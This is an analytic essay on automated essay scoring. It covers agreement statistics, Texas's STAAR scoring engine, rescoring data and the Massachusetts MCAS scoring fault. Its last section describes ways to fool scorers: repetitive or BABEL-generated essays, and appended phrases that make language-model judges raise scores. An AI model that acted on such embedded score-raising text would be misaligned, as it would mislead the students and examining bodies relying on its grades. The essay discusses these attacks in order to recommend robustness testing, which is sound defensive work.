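|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.986 | 0.896 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Moderate noise | 0.701 | 0.737 | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Heavy noise | 0.464 | 0.565 | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Average raised | 0.661 | 0.783 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Spread stretched | 0.678 | 0.851 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The last two rows have nearly the same PRMSE and both easily pass the 0.70 rule for QWK, but their effects on students were very different on the shortest test.

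Casabianca and colleagues suggest that a testing body avoid using scores with a PRMSE below 0.70 unless it has other evidence for them, such as correlations with an outside measure of the same ability. Between 0.70 and about 0.95, the decision should also depend on how much the task counts and what is at stake for students. The PRMSE must exceed 0.95 before there is little room for the program to add influences that the human ratings lack.

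These limits come from a single task worth 5 percent of the points on the full test and 9 percent on the shortest. In an exam that consists of one essay, no points from other tasks would dilute the program's errors, and the study gives good reason to expect that the minimum should be higher.

Programs tested on ASAP fall in the middle band. Dividing NPCR's average QWK of 0.817 by the average ceiling of 0.926 gives an estimated correlation with true scores of about 0.88, which implies a PRMSE of at most 0.78. A PRMSE of 0.95 would require an average QWK of about 0.90.

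### Texas and its 3.2 million essays

Texas began using a scoring engine for written answers on its state tests, called STAAR, in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the engine did on that spring's reading and writing tests, which produced 9.7 million responses, a third of them essays.

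| | ASAP benchmark | Texas essays, spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12,978 on eight prompts | 3,222,575 on eight prompts |
| Training essays per prompt | About 430 to 1,080 | About 1,760 to 5,700 in the final round |
| Essays the program finds hard | Count like any other | Go to human raters |
| Blank, copied or very short essays | No separate treatment | Get zero automatically |
| Final score | The human score | The engine's score for about 70 percent |

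The contractor, Cambium Assessment, trained the engine separately on each prompt, first with answers from earlier trials. A few days after the tests closed, it trained the engine again on a sample of that spring's essays and rescored everything. Texas therefore did not have to rely on the engine's accuracy on prompts it had not been trained on.

The engine scored every response, and the state then sent 28 percent of them to people, whose scores replaced the engine's. About a tenth of all responses were sent at random, as a check. Others were sent because software had flagged them as unusual, or because a separate statistical model found the engine's score unlikely to match a human one.

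Two people rated each of these essays for ideas, from 0 to 3, and for conventions such as grammar, from 0 to 2. A student's score on each trait was the sum of the two ratings. In the random sample, the engine's QWK with these sums was between 0.81 and 0.92 on all sixteen combinations of prompt and trait. The agency's minimum was 0.70, but a more informative standard is the agreement that another pair of human raters would have reached. That agreement equals the reliability of a sum of two ratings, which is between 0.80 and 0.91 here when estimated with the formula for R₂. The engine's QWK was within 0.03 of this estimate for every combination.

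This is better than the usual programs do on ASAP, though the comparison slightly favors the engine. An expert's score replaced the two ratings when they were more than one point apart, so a second pair of ratings treated the same way would probably have agreed with the first a little better than the formula predicts.

The engine's average essay scores were also within 0.04 standard deviations of the human averages for girls, boys, Black, Latino and White students, students from poor families and English learners. This is good evidence that the engine did not add bias against these groups, but the comparison would not reveal bias in the human raters' scores.

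The agency concluded that every question met its criteria on the full random sample, but one result looks less secure. On a tenth-grade short-answer question, the engine's exact agreement was 4.6 points below the human raters' on that sample, within the limit of 5.25. The sample included answers that the contractor had used for training. On answers held back from training, the gap was 7.1 points.

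The engine did much worse on the essays it was least sure of. Its QWK on them was below 0.70 in fourteen of the sixteen cases and as low as 0.38, which is a good reason to send them to people. But people found them hard too, and in the separate ratings of these essays, the QWK between two raters was only 0.32 to 0.64. Part of the drop is because the essays' scores were closer together than usual. Still, a student whose essay went to human raters for this reason got a score that two other raters might well have changed.

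### Raters who agree on 91 percent of essays

Every rule that compares a program with human raters depends on how well the raters agree, and some reported agreement is surprisingly high. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 14,949 narrative responses from a state's interim tests in grades 6 to 8, each scored from 0 to 4 by two trained raters. The raters gave the same score about 91.4 percent of the time, with a QWK between 0.94 and 0.96.

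According to the 2012 vendor study, ASAP's raters gave matching scores to 59 to 76 percent of the essays on prompts 1 to 6. The Texas raters did so for 60 to 74 percent of essays. Texas used three- and four-point scales, which make matching easier than a five-point scale does.

A simple model gives an estimate of how precise the raters would need to be. Suppose essays are spread evenly along the scale, and each rater judges an essay's quality with a small random error and then rounds to a whole number. Two raters disagree when a rounding boundary falls between their judgments, and for small errors the chance of that equals the average distance between the judgments. A disagreement rate of 8.6 percent then implies errors of about 0.08 of a score point, compared with about 0.32 on ASAP's prompt 1, where raters disagreed on 36 percent of essays.

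Raters judging stories independently are unlikely to agree that closely, so the agreement probably has another explanation. Some responses may be very easy to score. If many students met one of the rubric's conditions for an automatic zero, raters would nearly always agree on those students. Each grade also had only one task, so raters could train on it thoroughly. Less reassuringly, the second rater may have seen the first one's score, or the file may contain scores that somebody had already corrected.

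Similarly, the essays that Cambium received for retraining in Texas were mostly ones on which the two raters had agreed. Human–human QWK for ideas on the fourth-grade prompt was therefore 0.82 among the retraining essays that Cambium kept for testing, compared with 0.73 in the full random sample. The agency acknowledges that the higher figures are false. Exact agreement was only two points higher, though, so a filter like this would not be enough to produce 91 percent.

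Such figures can decide whether a program passes. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, score 500 responses from each grade. The best instructions included example responses and explained how the evidence in each one led to its score. The model's QWK was 0.81 in grade 6, 0.85 in grade 7 and 0.89 in grade 8, all well above 0.70. It still fails the human–human rule in grade 6, where its QWK was 0.15 below the raters' agreement with each other. Measured against ASAP's average human–human agreement of 0.754, the same results would pass in every grade.

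### Errors found after the results went out

Texas schools can ask for a human to rescore a student's answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that schools made 2,758 such requests for reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about one for every five requests. Computers had originally given 58 percent of the scores that went up, and people 42 percent.

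These numbers don't show that the engine was worse than the human scorers. If it scored about 72 percent of responses alone in 2026, as it did in 2024, human scores were nearly twice as likely to be raised as the engine's scores. People also scored the hardest responses, which may explain the difference.

The share of scores changed by rescoring isn't an error rate either. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed less than 0.5 percent of all open-ended reading responses, from 3.2 million students. But the state reread only the answers that schools challenged, and a school has little reason to challenge a score that is too high. The director of a school accountability group attributed the growth in requests to greater awareness of the process, so it may reflect changes in schools more than changes in scoring.

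Simpler scoring can also go wrong on a larger scale. Menchaca (2026) reported in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that in September 2026 about 27,200 Texas students got extra credit for answers of a word, phrase or number after content experts reviewed them. The scoring engine had not graded any of those answers. The corrections raised the state's ratings of nine campuses and five districts.

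In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some students' scores on the state test didn't fit their essays and told the principal. An assistant superintendent reread three of the essays. Two of the scores were off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had received a zero, and she gave it a 6 out of 7. The state's contractor, Cognia, then traced the errors to a technical fault and rescored the affected essays, about 1,400 out of 750,000. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, repeats the state's statement that the errors affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district.

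The state already had people score 10 percent of the essays as a check. If it chose them at random, the 75,000 essays that people also read should have included about 140 of the faulty scores. These would barely have changed an overall agreement figure. Even if all 140 were six points off, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, QWK would have fallen by only about 0.015. A list of every essay on which the computer and the human differed by three points or more would have been much more useful, because a run of zeros next to human scores of 6 is easy to notice.

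The teacher caught it because the state sends schools preliminary results and gives them time to report problems. Benchmarks have no similar check, since nobody who knows the students looks at the scores.

### Essays written to fool the program

Students who know that a computer will read their essays may tailor their writing to it. Texas gives an automatic zero to essays of eight words or fewer, to essays that mostly repeat the same text, and to essays that copy at least 80 percent of their wording from the test materials. In spring 2024, 4.7 percent of essays were too short and 3.9 percent were copied. When ETS invited people to try to fool e-rater around 2001, one of the most successful entries repeated a few paragraphs 37 times.

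In 2014, Perelman and students from MIT and Harvard wrote the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL), which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. A commercial scoring product gave a BABEL essay about privacy 5.4 points out of 6. Researchers at ETS later developed a way to detect BABEL essays, but it may not work on essays from other generators.

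A test on sincere essays can't reveal this weakness, however many essays it includes. Students who use precise, unusual words in such essays also tend to have more to say, so a program that rewards the words will agree with raters who reward the ideas. A program that follows the argument and one that measures vocabulary and length could give identical scores to all of ASAP's essays. QWK, PRMSE and every other statistic in this field depend only on those scores, so both programs would get the same result. They would differ only on an essay with impressive words and no argument, which the students who wrote the ASAP essays had no reason to write.

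The Texas figures have the same limitation, because the agency removed flagged responses before it calculated agreement. Cambium also wanted to train a model to recognize responses that human raters mark as unscorable, such as off-topic ones, but for most questions it couldn't because the sample contained too few of them.

A BABEL essay would probably avoid an automatic zero in Texas because it is long, original and not repetitive. The state also sends an essay to an expert if too many of its words did not appear in the engine's training essays, so a generated essay with rare words might be caught. One that used only the vocabulary of a good tenth-grader might not be, and a human would then read it only if it was picked in the random check, flagged for low confidence, or given an unusual combination of scores.

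ASAP can still be useful for this kind of test if researchers alter the essays, as Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues did in *Evaluation Toolkit for Robustness Testing of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2022). They found that changing up to a quarter of an essay by adding unrelated material did not lower the programs' scores, and on average raised them. A careful rater would presumably have marked those essays down.

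Language models that follow a rubric should recognize nonsense better than earlier programs did, but they have a new weakness because they receive the essay and the instructions as one text. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found short phrases that raised a model's score for almost any text when added to the end. Phrases developed on one small model could also mislead others. Models were much easier to fool when they scored a text on a scale than when they compared two texts. The experiments used summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies, not essays, and the models are now old.

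An examining body could run its own version of these tests with little work before adopting a program. Essays on one prompt can serve as off-topic answers to another, and a few lines of code can shuffle an essay's sentences, repeat its best paragraph or append a request for full marks. The examining body should report the results separately from the main agreement figure. If 20 such essays are added to 1,800 sincere ones and the program wrongly gives all 20 top marks, its QWK may fall by only a few hundredths.
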